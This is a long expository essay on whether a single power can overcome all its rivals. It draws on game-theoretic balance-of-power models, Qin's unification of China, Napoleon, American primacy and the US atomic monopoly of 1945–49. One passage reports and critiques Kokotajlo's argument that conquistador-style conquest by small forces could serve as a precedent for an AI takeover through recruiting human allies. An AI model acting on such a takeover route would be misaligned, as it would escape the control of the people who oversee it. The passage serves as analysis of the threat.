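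R. Harrison Wagner (1986), in a *World Politics* article on game theory and the balance of power, took this reasoning to its limit by assuming, in effect, that the larger side always wins. Niou and Ordeshook (1986) made the same assumption in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* and added that leaders want more resources but temper this desire with concern for their country's survival. In such a game, a state with more than half of all resources can defeat all the others together and absorb them. Any other state that cares about survival will therefore refuse to help a rival gain more than half.

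Take A, B and C again, with a total of 300 units. Nobody has more than 150, so nobody can win alone, but any two can defeat the third. Suppose A and B threaten C. A can expect to gain at most 30 units from the war, which would bring it to 150. With more than that, it could go on to absorb B, so B will not help it get more. C therefore offers A the 30 units now. A avoids a war and still gets as much as it could have won. The holdings become 150, 100 and 50.

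The distribution of resources then stops changing. B and C together have exactly as much as A, so neither side can defeat the other. B will not join A in another attack on C if A would get any of the spoils, because A would then have more than half of all resources. A has no reason to join if B would get them all. C has survived but lost more than a third of its resources. It could also have saved itself by bringing B up to 150, but it would have had to give up 50 units.

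Other threats lead to other frozen distributions. If A and C threatened B, for example, B would cede the 30 units and the holdings would become 150, 70 and 80. The other states may have no strategic reason to save a small state. With holdings of 130, 90, 70 and 10, any two of the three larger states have a majority, and no majority needs the smallest. States may disappear in these games, but the process stops before only one remains.

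Even a contest that the stronger side is certain to win therefore need not end with a single winner. If two states are unequal, the stronger eliminates the weaker, but when there are three, the survival of B and C depends on whether they see the danger and act before A holds more than half the total.

### When partners fear being next

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, identifies a further obstacle to elimination. It models groups without strong institutions, such as juntas, in which any coalition with more than half the power can eliminate the other members.

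Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The members with 4 and 5 could together eliminate the member with 3, but the member with 5 would then have more than half of the remaining power and could eliminate its partner. The member with 4 foresees this and refuses. The weaker partner in each of the other possible pairs faces the same danger, so all three survive. The stronger partner could promise restraint, but nothing would make it keep the promise once the third member was gone. Forethought's bloc of 51 people has the same problem, because its members might go on to exclude one another.

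Having the most power can even be a liability. If a fourth member joins with a power of 10, more than anyone else has, the other three still have 12 of the 22 units and can eliminate the newcomer. They can do so safely because each of them will still be protected afterwards. With a power of 13, however, the newcomer would have more than half of the total and would eliminate the other three.

Small changes can alter these results. If the powers are 4, 4 and 5, the two equal members can eliminate the strongest, since neither could then eliminate the other. Stricter voting rules can also make a member less safe. If elimination takes more than 60 per cent of the power, the members with 4 and 5 can eliminate the one with 3, because the stronger partner will then have only 56 per cent of the remaining power, too little to eliminate the other.

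The outcome also depends on what happens to the losers' power. In this model it vanishes, but in the balance-of-power games the victors absorb it and can divide it so that they end up equal. If the members with 4 and 5 could take 2 and 1 units from the member with 3, both would have 6 and neither would need to fear the other. That is why C, in the earlier example, had to give something up to survive, whereas the member with 3 is safe without doing so. Elimination is easier where conquerors can share out factories and territory than where the loser's power is personal and disappears with the loser.

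Real partners do not always look ahead. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev joined Joseph Stalin against Leon Trotsky after Lenin fell ill, and Stalin then turned on both. Stalin made a similar mistake in 1939 when he divided Poland with Hitler, who invaded the Soviet Union 22 months later.

### From the models to real rivalries

Hirshleifer's formula requires a value for m. In principle, one could estimate it from past conflicts, since the odds of victory equal the ratio of efforts raised to the power m. If sides with twice the forces of their enemies won 80 per cent of wars, the odds would be 4 to 1 and m would be 2. If they won 60 per cent, m would be about 0.6. But wars are not a random sample of conflicts. A state that expects to lose badly may give in without fighting, so the most unequal contests may never appear in the record. Jia and colleagues also list other problems of estimation,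 including the quality of the data and the fact that contestants choose their own efforts.

Battles may also have a higher m than wars. Hirshleifer cites Trevor Dupuy's study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which the returns to extra force generally rose until the sides were about equal, which suggests that a small superiority on the battlefield is worth a great deal. But Napoleon lost his empire despite winning most of his battles. An army that wins a battle may still have to cross a continent, garrison it and make its people work. The table leaves out these difficulties because it counts whatever the leader takes as fully useful in the next round. Fearon (1997), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, observes that gaining territory can raise a state's later military capability. The size of that increase, after the costs of occupation,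 may matter as much as m.

How close a state is to the half-share threshold depends on what is measured. In 2024 the United States had roughly 4 per cent of the world's people, a quarter of its output at market exchange rates and more than a third of its military spending. In the games, the threshold applies to the force that a state can bring against all the others, which none of these figures measures. Whether that force is enough depends partly on how well the others cooperate. If B and C can use only 60 per cent of their combined 180 units against A, they have 108, and A wins with its 120. At that level of cooperation, the threshold falls from half to 37.5 per cent.

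Defence and distance raise the share of total strength a state needs to overcome everyone else. If attackers need three times the defenders' strength, as an old military rule of thumb says, that share is 75 per cent. Hionis notes in *Nonparasitic Warlords and Geographic Distance* that the theory of conflict still seldom includes geography. In his model, two warlords sit at opposite ends of a line, and the one closer to the fighting hires fewer warriors and produces more. Distance therefore affects how much each side arms as well as how well its forces fight.

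Uncertainty blurs the threshold further. If m is 2, a state with 60 per cent of all resources has only a 69 per cent chance of defeating the rest in an all-out war. Leaders who already have most of what they want might well decline a 31 per cent risk of losing it. Rival states also have to guess how strong the leading state will become. They may underestimate it and unite too late, or attack a state that was never going to hold more than half of all resources.

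In all these models the loser cannot punish the winner. Nuclear weapons change that, so greater resources no longer determine the outcome. Suppose a state with 60 per cent of the world's wealth is certain to conquer the rest, but the defenders can destroy half of everything before they fall. The conqueror ends up with 50 per cent of the original total, less than it had before the war. It gains only if less than 40 per cent is destroyed. A state with a second-strike capability can threaten far more destruction than that, and a fairly small economy can afford one. A high m or a majority of the world's resources then makes an advantage decisive only if its holder can prevent the retaliation.

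Growth or innovation can upset the frozen distribution of 150, 100 and 50. If A's economy grows by 5 per cent and the others' by 3 per cent, a year later A has 157.5 units against their combined 154.5, and under the rules of the game it can absorb them. B and C would have reason to act while they were still strong enough. Ordeshook's later book, *Balance of Power*, adds resource growth, preventive war, the costs of war and geography to the theory.

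An invention can change the balance of power faster than growth can. If A's 120 units suddenly become as effective as 240, A is stronger than B and C together without having taken anything from them. In the balance-of-power games, states keep a rival from dominating by refusing to help it further once they see it approaching half of the total. This safeguard may fail against a new weapon, because other states can see a rival annex a province but may not learn of the weapon until it is ready.

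## How often has one power overcome all its rivals?

Several powers have conquered every rival within their reach, but none has ruled the world. Qin, a kingdom in western China, had conquered the other Chinese states by 221 BC, and Rome held the whole Mediterranean coast by the first century AD. The two largest empires in history, the British and the Mongol, held about a quarter and a sixth of the Earth's land. Scholars disagree about whether conquests like Qin's and Rome's were exceptions or a common result of rivalry between states.

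### Does too much power provoke opposition?

Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist behind the best-known modern version of balance-of-power theory, thought such cases were exceptions. He wrote that in international politics "success leads to failure", because a state that gathers too much power arouses the opposition of others (quoted in Schweller 1994, *Bandwagoning for Profit*). He expected this wherever states live in anarchy and want to survive, but most of the evidence came from modern Europe.

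Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They drew on eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, which Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) published in full in *The Balance of Power in World History*. Two of the eight concern Rome, so they cover seven groups of states:

| States | Strongest power | Did it absorb its rivals? | What ended its dominance |
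|---|---|---|---|
| Near East, 900–600 BC | Assyria | Most of them, including Egypt for a time | Babylonians and Medes destroyed its capital in 612 BC |
| Greece and Persia, 5th century BC | Persia | No, a Greek alliance drove it back in 480–479 BC | It never dominated Greece |
| Mediterranean, from about 200 BC | Rome | Yes, but not Parthia to the east | The western empire fell in the 5th century AD |
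| India, about 600–232 BC | Magadha | Nearly all of them | The empire broke up by about 185 BC |
| China, 656–221 BC | Qin | Yes | Rebels overthrew the dynasty by 206 BC |
| The Americas, 1400–1800 | Aztecs and Incas, then Spain | Many of their neighbours | Spain overthrew both empires in the 1520s and 1530s |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China | No, Korea and Japan kept their own rulers | European and Japanese expansion in the 19th century |

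Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that this record is inconsistent with any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. States often tried to resist the strongest power, but each preferred to let others bear the burden, and they could not always tell which power was the most dangerous. Around 201 BC, for example, several Greek states feared the nearby kings of Macedon and Syria and asked Rome for help. Rome, which was the greater threat, defeated both kings and controlled Greece by 146 BC.

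The outcome also depended on whether a conqueror could govern what it took, as Assyria did by turning defeated kingdoms into provinces and deporting their people. Outsiders who came into contact with a group of states could also restore the balance among them or overthrow the dominant power, as Spain did in the Americas. A power that ruled the whole world would not face this danger, so the fall of regional empires is weaker evidence about a singleton than it first appears.

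Eight studies can show that balancing sometimes fails, but they cannot establish how often. Great empires may leave more records than groups of small states, which would make them easier to study. The results also depend on how scholars classify each case. China was far stronger than Korea for centuries and received tribute from it, but Korean kings ran their own country. That counts as a failure to balance if the theory is meant to rule out hegemony, but not if it is meant to rule out only conquest. The results also depend on which states scholars include. Rome had no equal around the Mediterranean, but it had one farther east in Parthia, which destroyed a Roman army in 53 BC.

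The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed this volume and three others in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and thought that at most a weak version of the theory could be saved. He explained in a blog post, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), that this version would separate Waltz's mechanisms from his predictions about their overall result. States may well arm and ally against a threat, but they will not necessarily succeed.

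### Why Europe resisted land powers more than sea powers

Europe fits the theory better than most regions. In a 2005 study of European great-power alliances from 1495 onwards, Jack Levy and William Thompson found that the other powers tended to unite against the leading land power once it held roughly a third of the great powers' military strength. They found no such tendency when the leading power was weaker, according to their summary in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007). A third is well below the formal models' threshold of half, so European states seem to have acted while they still had a margin of safety.

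Great powers behaved differently towards sea powers. Levy and Thompson (2010) examined the same five centuries in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* and found that coalitions against the leading naval power were much less common. These coalitions became fewer and smaller as power at sea became more concentrated. Great powers were also more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. Navies also threaten territory less than armies do, since they can ruin a country's trade but cannot march on an inland capital.

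The rule has exceptions, such as the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Netherlands fought Britain, then the leading sea power. Counting alliances also leaves out states that resist by building up their own forces, as Germany did when it began a large battle fleet in 1898. States that accept another state's control of the sea may still fight if that state tries to control them. Britain could protect an overseas empire with its navy, but could not use it to rule France or Russia.

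### How Qin conquered its rivals

Ancient China is the clearest case of a balance of power that worked for a long time and then failed. Victoria Tin-bor Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) compares the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BC with the European states of 1495 to 1815. Both groups fought often, formed alliances and built bureaucracies, but only the Chinese states ended up under one ruler.

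For the first three centuries, China looked much as Waltz would expect. An alliance led by the state of Qi checked the southern state of Chu in 656 BC. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BC, overextended itself and fell to a neighbour in 473 BC. Wei attacked two neighbours in the fourth century BC, and Qi defeated it both times. Qin was one of the weaker great powers in these years and lost much territory to Wei.

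In 356 BC Qin began a series of reforms. It removed the nobility from government and set up a chain of officials reaching from the court down to individual households. It gave land to all registered men, taxed almost everything they produced beyond what they needed to live, and conscripted them. Soldiers could win land and honours for victories, while deserters faced torture or death. Other states had tried most of these measures, but Qin applied them more thoroughly. Qin started 7 per cent of the 161 wars involving great powers in the three centuries before the reforms, and 54 per cent of the 95 such wars in the period that followed.

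The reforms gave Qin the means to expand, but the other states could still have stopped it if they had worked together. Diplomats of the time called such an alliance *hezong*. Qin's strategy, *lianheng*, was to divide its enemies and deal with them one at a time. In 312 BC Chu and Qi, the two strongest states, were allies. The king of Qin offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. Chu agreed, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. The king of Chu was furious and attacked Qin. Qi did not help, and Chu lost badly and had to give Qin 600 *li* of territory.

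The other six states also kept fighting each other. More than a quarter of the wars after 356 BC included attacks among them, and Qin often invaded a state that was already at war elsewhere. Until 288 BC Qi was at least as strong as Qin, so it was reasonable to fear Qi more, and Qin used this fear to turn the alliances against Qi. Qin was plainly the greatest threat only after a coalition crushed Qi in 284 BC, and by then most of the states that might have resisted Qin were badly weakened. Zhao was still strong, but it made peace with Qin in 279 BC, which left Qin free to seize the western half of Chu.

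Hui counts only eight allied responses to the 51 wars that Qin started, 47 of which Qin won. Qin also killed defeated soldiers in huge numbers so that its enemies could not rebuild their armies. By 257 BC it held about half the territory of all seven states, the critical share in the formal models. Yet ten years later an alliance under a single commander from Wei defeated Qin and drove it back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the commander wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and no effective alliance formed again.

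Qin then conquered the remaining states one by one between 230 and 221 BC. As it advanced, it offered large bribes to prevent a last-minute alliance. It could also absorb whole countries quickly because they already had officials and tax systems that it could turn into its own prefectures and counties.

The new emperor fought along several frontiers and imposed heavier taxes, forced labour and military service on his subjects. Rebellions broke out soon after his death in 210 BC, and by 206 BC the dynasty had collapsed. The Han dynasty rebuilt the unified empire with much of the same administrative system, but China later broke up again several times, once for more than two centuries. The early Han emperors also had to send gifts to the Xiongnu, a nomadic confederation to the north that they could not defeat. Qin had conquered all its Chinese rivals, but its territory held perhaps a tenth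 of humanity.

### Why Napoleon failed

Hui thinks Europe took a different path partly because its rulers paid for war in ways that weakened them. From the 1490s, France and its main rivals, the Habsburgs, hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices. Mercenaries mutinied when rulers could not pay them, and lenders took control of future tax revenues in return for cash. Even the strongest states struggled to win decisively or profit from the territory they took.

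The French Revolution ended much of this. France introduced conscription, reformed its taxes and promoted officers on merit, including Napoleon. Like Qin, Napoleon benefited from enemies who did not fight together. Prussia stayed neutral when Austria and Russia fought him in 1805, and Austria did the same when Prussia went to war in 1806. By 1810 nearly every state on the continent west of Russia was under his rule, allied with him or too weak to oppose him.

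Napoleon depended on his allies far more than Qin had. When he invaded Russia in 1812, allies supplied about half of his 600,000 troops. Qin had raised an army of the same size against Chu from its own people alone, though France probably had more inhabitants than all the Warring States combined. After the retreat from Moscow, Prussia and then Austria changed sides. In 1813 they joined Russia and Sweden to defeat Napoleon at Leipzig, and Britain helped pay for their armies. Napoleon had beaten Prussia and Austria several times but left both with governments that could rebuild their forces. Hui argues that a conqueror who needs defeated states as allies cannot destroy them as Qin did.

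Britain could also borrow cheaply because Parliament reliably paid its debts, and in 1805 its navy had removed any serious danger of invasion. Napoleon tried to ruin Britain by closing the continent's ports to its goods. Russia's refusal to keep up this blockade was one of the main reasons he invaded it. Even if he had won there, Britain would still have been out of his reach and the United States outside his control.

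Scholars disagree about whether other states defeated Napoleon by balancing against him or he defeated himself by attacking too many countries. Several point out that European states often made peace with him or joined him when balance-of-power theory predicts they would resist. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule everyone must eventually attack allies and neutrals, so what matters is how well a conqueror prepares for it. Both explanations can be partly right. The invasion of Russia destroyed Napoleon's army, but he raised another within months, and it took a coalition to beat that one.

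Comparing Qin with Napoleon cannot show which difference mattered most, because all the differences Hui lists (administration, ruthlessness, dependence on allies and the timing of reform) favoured Qin. She also rejects some rival explanations. China, like Europe, had mountains and great rivers that could have protected its separate states, and it seems unlikely that bronze and iron weapons favoured conquest more than artillery did. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao disputes her account of why the two regions diverged, but Hui maintains in a review of his book that his analysis is largely consistent with hers.

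### Conquest by small forces

Qin spent more than a century building up its strength before its final conquests, but some Europeans of the sixteenth century appear to have won empires with almost no resources. In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo used Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean as precedents for a takeover by AI. He argued that a small group can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even if its technology is only moderately better, its members quarrel and it knows little about the region when it arrives. If so, an AI might not need a large share of the world's resources before it tried to take over.

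Cortés landed in 1519 with fewer than 600 soldiers. His steel weapons, horses and guns helped, but they were not enough to hold the Aztec capital. In June 1520 its inhabitants drove him out and killed several hundred of his men. Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed many of its people, including the new emperor. Cortés besieged and captured the city in 1521 with an army in which Spaniards made up no more than a few per cent. He had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, which had fought the Aztecs for decades.

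Pizarro had only 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in November 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother. The war had begun after the previous emperor died, possibly in an epidemic that had spread ahead of the Spaniards. Pizarro then gained allies among peoples the Incas had conquered and among supporters of the defeated half-brother. Even so, rebels besieged the Spaniards in Cusco during a major revolt in 1536, and an Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

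Kokotajlo answered the objection that disease explains the Spanish conquests by pointing to Albuquerque, who faced peoples already exposed to the same illnesses as Europeans. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510, lost it within months and retook it the same year. In 1511 he captured Malacca, one of the richest ports in Asia, with roughly a thousand men. But he failed to take Aden in 1513, and Portugal never ruled the interior of India or Persia. Its heavily armed ships could dominate ports and sea routes, and rulers with large armies inland often found it easier to trade with the Portuguese than to fight them. A small force without the help of a catastrophic epidemic won a network of harbours, much less than Spain gained in Mexico and Peru.

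The conquerors' reliance on allies only partly refutes Kokotajlo. Cortés's skill included finding enemies of the Aztecs and persuading them to fight, and an AI might also recruit people who expected to benefit. But these alliances depended on existing divisions. The Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat a hated neighbour and did not know that Spain would end up ruling them as well. People today who feared an AI takeover would have more warning of what it might mean, although the Chinese states had plenty of warning about Qin and still failed to unite.

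The three cases were also chosen from the successes, and a fair estimate of the chance of success would have to include all such expeditions. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four members of his expedition reached Mexico City. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed largely independent for three centuries. Spain had only 1 or 2 per cent of the world's population, so the cases do show that a modest state could conquer much larger populations. But because the conquistadors had that state behind them, able to send more ships and men, the cases are not evidence that a few hundred people could have done it alone.

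### American primacy after 1991

The United States came closer than any earlier power to having no equal in the world. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States became the only state able to send large forces to every part of the world. By the end of the decade, according to G. John Ikenberry, it accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the world's spending on military research and development. In 1999 the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, described it as predominant in economic, monetary, technological and cultural terms.

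That year William Wohlforth, who later worked on the eight case studies, argued in "The Stability of a Unipolar World" that this position could last for decades. The American lead was so large that only an alliance of nearly all the other major powers could match it. Those powers were close together and the United States was across an ocean, so each had more reason to fear its neighbours than the United States. If China or Russia grew much stronger, nearby states would probably turn to the United States for protection, so balancing would favour the leading power. Levy and Thompson were similarly not puzzled by the lack of a coalition against the United States, since great powers had rarely united against leading sea powers.

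Other scholars expected more resistance. In 1993 the political scientist Christopher Layne predicted that new great powers would end American predominance between 2000 and 2010. He later described a milder response, "leash-slipping", in which states that do not expect the leader to attack them still build up their forces so that they can follow an independent foreign policy. Widening the meaning of balancing to include this makes the theory harder to disprove, because almost any increase in military strength might then count as opposition.

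In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Nuno Monteiro agreed that American military predominance could last, but gave a different reason. The other major powers had nuclear weapons, so they did not need to match American conventional forces to be safe from conquest. He did not expect American predominance to produce peace, since weaker states without nuclear weapons might still resist. By his count, the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the end of the Cold War.

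Those wars also showed how little control military superiority could bring. In 2003 the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkey, a NATO ally. The United States overthrew the Iraqi government in three weeks but then spent years fighting insurgents. In Afghanistan it removed the Taliban from power in 2001, but they returned 20 years later. An American government more willing to kill civilians might have kept control of more territory, as Qin did, but American voters and allies were unlikely to accept that.

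Since then America's economic lead has narrowed. China's output at market exchange rates rose from about 6 per cent of America's in 1991 to nearly two thirds in 2024. The Cato Institute (2025), which favours a smaller American military role abroad, calls the United States overstretched and describes China as a great-power competitor. In 2023 Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth replied to similar claims, arguing that American power had declined but that no other state yet matched it. They gave more weight to military reach and advanced technology than to total output. Defense Priorities, another think tank that favours restraint, describes a related dispute over whether trying to remain dominant keeps the world stable or exhausts the leader and provokes others to oppose it.

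The United States did little to stop China's rise when the American lead was greatest. It supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, and American companies invested heavily there. Using force would have been dangerous, because China already had about 20 nuclear missiles that could reach the continental United States.

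## Did the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 amount to a decisive advantage?

Between August 1945 and August 1949, no other country could have retaliated against an American atomic attack with atomic weapons of its own. Even so, the United States probably could not have forced the Soviet Union to surrender quickly, let alone dominated all its rivals together. For most of the period it had few bombs, few aircraft to carry them and poor information about where to drop them. The Soviet army was also close enough to overrun much of Western Europe.

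### Bombs, bombers and targets

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official count. The last column of the table gives the higher figures from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

| Year | Official number of weapons | Total yield in megatons | NRDC figure |
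|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The two counts are probably consistent. Each NRDC figure is the average of the official figures for that year and the next, rounded up where necessary. The NRDC therefore seems to have treated the official figures as mid-year counts and used them to estimate year-end stockpiles. On either count, the arsenal was tiny until 1948. Even in 1949, all the bombs together had less than a third of the explosive power of the largest hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1954.

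These numbers also overstate how many bombs were ready for use, because the United States stored the bombs as parts. In April 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the weapons, told President Truman that it had no assembled bombs. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one.

At the end of the war, 46 B-29 bombers had been modified to carry atomic bombs, but only 23 of them were still operational at the end of 1946. By January 1949 there were more than 120 suitable aircraft and six bomb assembly teams, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. But the crews were not ready. That month General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, ordered a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, and no crew completed the mission as planned.

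In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, at a time when the country had material for one or two, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog. But the government was cutting its forces as fast as it could. The planned military budget for 1946 fell from $70 billion to $49 billion, and *Atomic Cowboys* (2026) describes plans to reduce the next one to $15 billion. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody 1995), an official air force history, dates the decision to build a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947, and even then tight budgets limited it.

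Very few people knew how weak the force was. Brien McMahon, the senator who had written most of the law on atomic energy, complained in a 1949 speech that the public could not tell whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes him as adding that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. Stalin may have known more than most of Congress, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who spied for the Soviet Union, had told his contact in 1945 how much uranium and plutonium the American plants produced each month.

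The Soviet Union had the advantage in ground forces. Western planners credited its army with 175 divisions, whereas the United States had one infantry division and a constabulary force in Germany. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in 1982 that this count overstated Soviet strength, because only about a third of the divisions were at full strength and half of the army's transport was still horse-drawn in 1950. The Soviet Union had also cut its armed forces from more than 11 million people to fewer than 3 million. But the Western armies in Europe were so small that American planners still expected to lose most of the continent at the start of a war.

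### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, how the planned atomic attack would affect the Soviet war effort. A committee of two officers each from the army, navy and air force reported to the Joint Chiefs the following May. Its report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), examined a war plan code-named TROJAN. Historians call it the Harmon Report.

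Under the plan, American bombers would attack 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. In the first two weeks they would hit 30 cities for which the air force thought it had adequate target information, while other aircraft photographed the remaining 40 for the second stage. By the end, the United States would have used most of its stockpile. Rosenberg gives the number of bombs as 133. If six assembly teams each took two days per bomb, they would have needed more than six weeks to prepare that many, so they would have had to start before the war to keep to the schedule.

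Harmon and colleagues assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because Forrestal had not asked them about the chances of delivery. They estimated up to 2.7 million deaths and another 4 million casualties among the 28 million people in the 70 cities. They expected the Soviet Union to lose 30 to 40 per cent of its industrial capacity, though not permanently. Direct damage accounted for only 20 to 30 per cent, and the rest came from a broader judgement about casualties, shock and the dependence of factories on one another.

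The committee thought the attack would probably wreck about three quarters of oil refining and all production of high-octane aviation fuel, but barely 1 per cent of electricity generation. If only half the bombs got through, deaths would fall to about 1.5 million and the damage to industry would roughly halve.

The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender. It predicted that the bombing would confirm to most Soviet people what their government had told them about foreign enemies and increase their will to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. It would weaken later as fuel and equipment ran short, but nobody knew how large its stocks were.

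Recent history supported this judgement. Germany had killed about 27 million Soviet citizens, ten times the committee's estimate for TROJAN. Soviet steel output had fallen by more than half between 1940 and 1942, while the committee expected the bombs to destroy 45 per cent of capacity. The Soviet Union had still kept fighting and won. The comparison is imperfect, because the German invasion did its damage over many months and the Soviet Union had American aid at the time. A month of atomic bombing might have caused a kind of shock that no country had experienced. The Joint Chiefs' draft memorandum to the secretary of defense therefore treated the psychological conclusions as informed opinion on a question that nobody could answer firmly.

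The bombers would also have needed bases close to the Soviet Union. TROJAN relied mainly on bases in Britain, with others around Suez and on Okinawa, and American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to try to seize or neutralise such bases early in a war. The committee still wanted to use the bomb early, because it was the only way to do serious damage quickly and would help the other forces win with fewer losses. It therefore saw the bomb as a very valuable weapon in a long war that armies and navies would still have to fight.

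### What the bomb achieved in diplomacy

A country can gain from a weapon without using it if others give way because they fear it. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped the atomic bomb would help him in roughly this way when he went to London in September 1945 to discuss peace treaties with the other foreign ministers. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and refused to yield on Eastern Europe, and the meeting ended without agreement. The historian David Holloway thinks the bomb made Soviet leaders more stubborn because they did not want to look intimidated. Byrnes reached a compromise on Romania and Bulgaria in Moscow that December, but it left Communists in control of both countries.

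Iran looks more like a success. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past the agreed deadline of March 1946, the United States protested, and the troops left by May. Truman claimed in 1952 that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, and in 1980 Senator Henry Jackson said Truman had told him of a threat to use the bomb. Historians have found no record of either. The Iranian prime minister had also promised the Soviet Union an oil concession, which gave it a reason to leave unrelated to the bomb. The Iranian parliament rejected the concession in 1947, after the troops had left.

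In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land and water routes to West Berlin. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air, and Truman sent B-29s to Britain, but Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that these aircraft were non-nuclear. Stalin kept the blockade going for another ten months and lifted it on 12 May 1949, after the airlift had shown that the city could hold out. The bomb may explain why he never shot down the transport planes, but he also had reasons apart from the bomb to avoid another war so soon after the last one.

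Wu (1972) concluded in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that the United States tried to use the bomb in place of large numbers of troops, but that the bomb was too powerful to be useful in the political struggles of these years. Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia and Hungary during the monopoly and were winning the Chinese civil war by its end. An atomic threat over any of these would have been hard to believe, because the attack would have been so much worse than the offence.

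In a 2013 article, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found the same weakness in a larger sample of about 200 military threats, made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change what it was doing. States with nuclear weapons succeeded about a fifth of the time, and states without them about a third. Once Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for other differences, nuclear weapons gave no clear advantage. By contrast, a 2009 study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal looked at international crises, with or without an explicit threat, and found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail against opponents without nuclear weapons.

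Both studies can be right. A weaker state may give way before anyone threatens it, and Sechser and Fuhrmann's figures would not include such cases. Their study also concerns threats meant to make a state give something up, which is harder than deterring it from attacking. The monopoly may have deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, although nobody has shown that Stalin planned one. But a power that could dominate the world should have been able to do much more, such as reopen the roads to Berlin.

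### The case for attacking first

Some people wanted the United States to fight a preventive war before it lost its monopoly and a rival grew stronger. Supporters of Bostrom's theory often mention two of the most famous advocates of such a war, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann. The evidence that Russell advocated it is much better than the evidence that von Neumann did.

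From 1945 Russell argued that the West should use its atomic monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, and should go to war if it refused. In a letter of May 1948 he wrote that such a war would be worthwhile even if the Soviet Union first overran and devastated Western Europe. That November, in a talk at Westminster School, he described three possibilities: war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, war afterwards, or submission. A newspaper reported that he had called for an attack. The published text of the talk is less blunt, though he plainly preferred the first possibility.

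In 1953 Russell called the story that he had favoured a preventive war a Communist invention, but in a 1959 BBC interview he said it was "entirely true". His defenders point out that he wanted a threat and expected the Soviet Union to give in. This fairly describes his usual position, but he accepted that the threat might have to be carried out.

Von Neumann's best-known remark on the subject is that if others said to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they said five o'clock, why not one. The source is Clay Blair's obituary of him in *Life* magazine in February 1957. Blair gave no date or occasion for the remark, and von Neumann could no longer confirm it. Later books often place it in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. The exact words should therefore carry little weight, but better evidence shows that the attitude was real. In 1951 he told Lewis Strauss,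 a former atomic energy commissioner, that he thought total war with the Soviet Union very probable, and he described himself to a Senate committee as more militaristic than most people.

Officials also considered preventive war. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally. Russell Buhite and William Christopher Hamel, in a 1990 article, documented support for preventive war in the armed forces, Congress, the press and universities between 1945 and 1955. Marc Trachtenberg argued in 1988 that people inside the government took the idea most seriously after the Soviet test, when they could see that their advantage was shrinking.

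Truman's government never adopted preventive war as a policy. Many officials thought that a surprise attack would be wrong and doubted that the public or allied countries would support one. NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, made the same moral argument. It also argued that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender and would leave it able to dominate most of Europe and Asia. Truman publicly rejected preventive war that September, and his navy secretary and an air force general were rebuked for speaking in favour of it.

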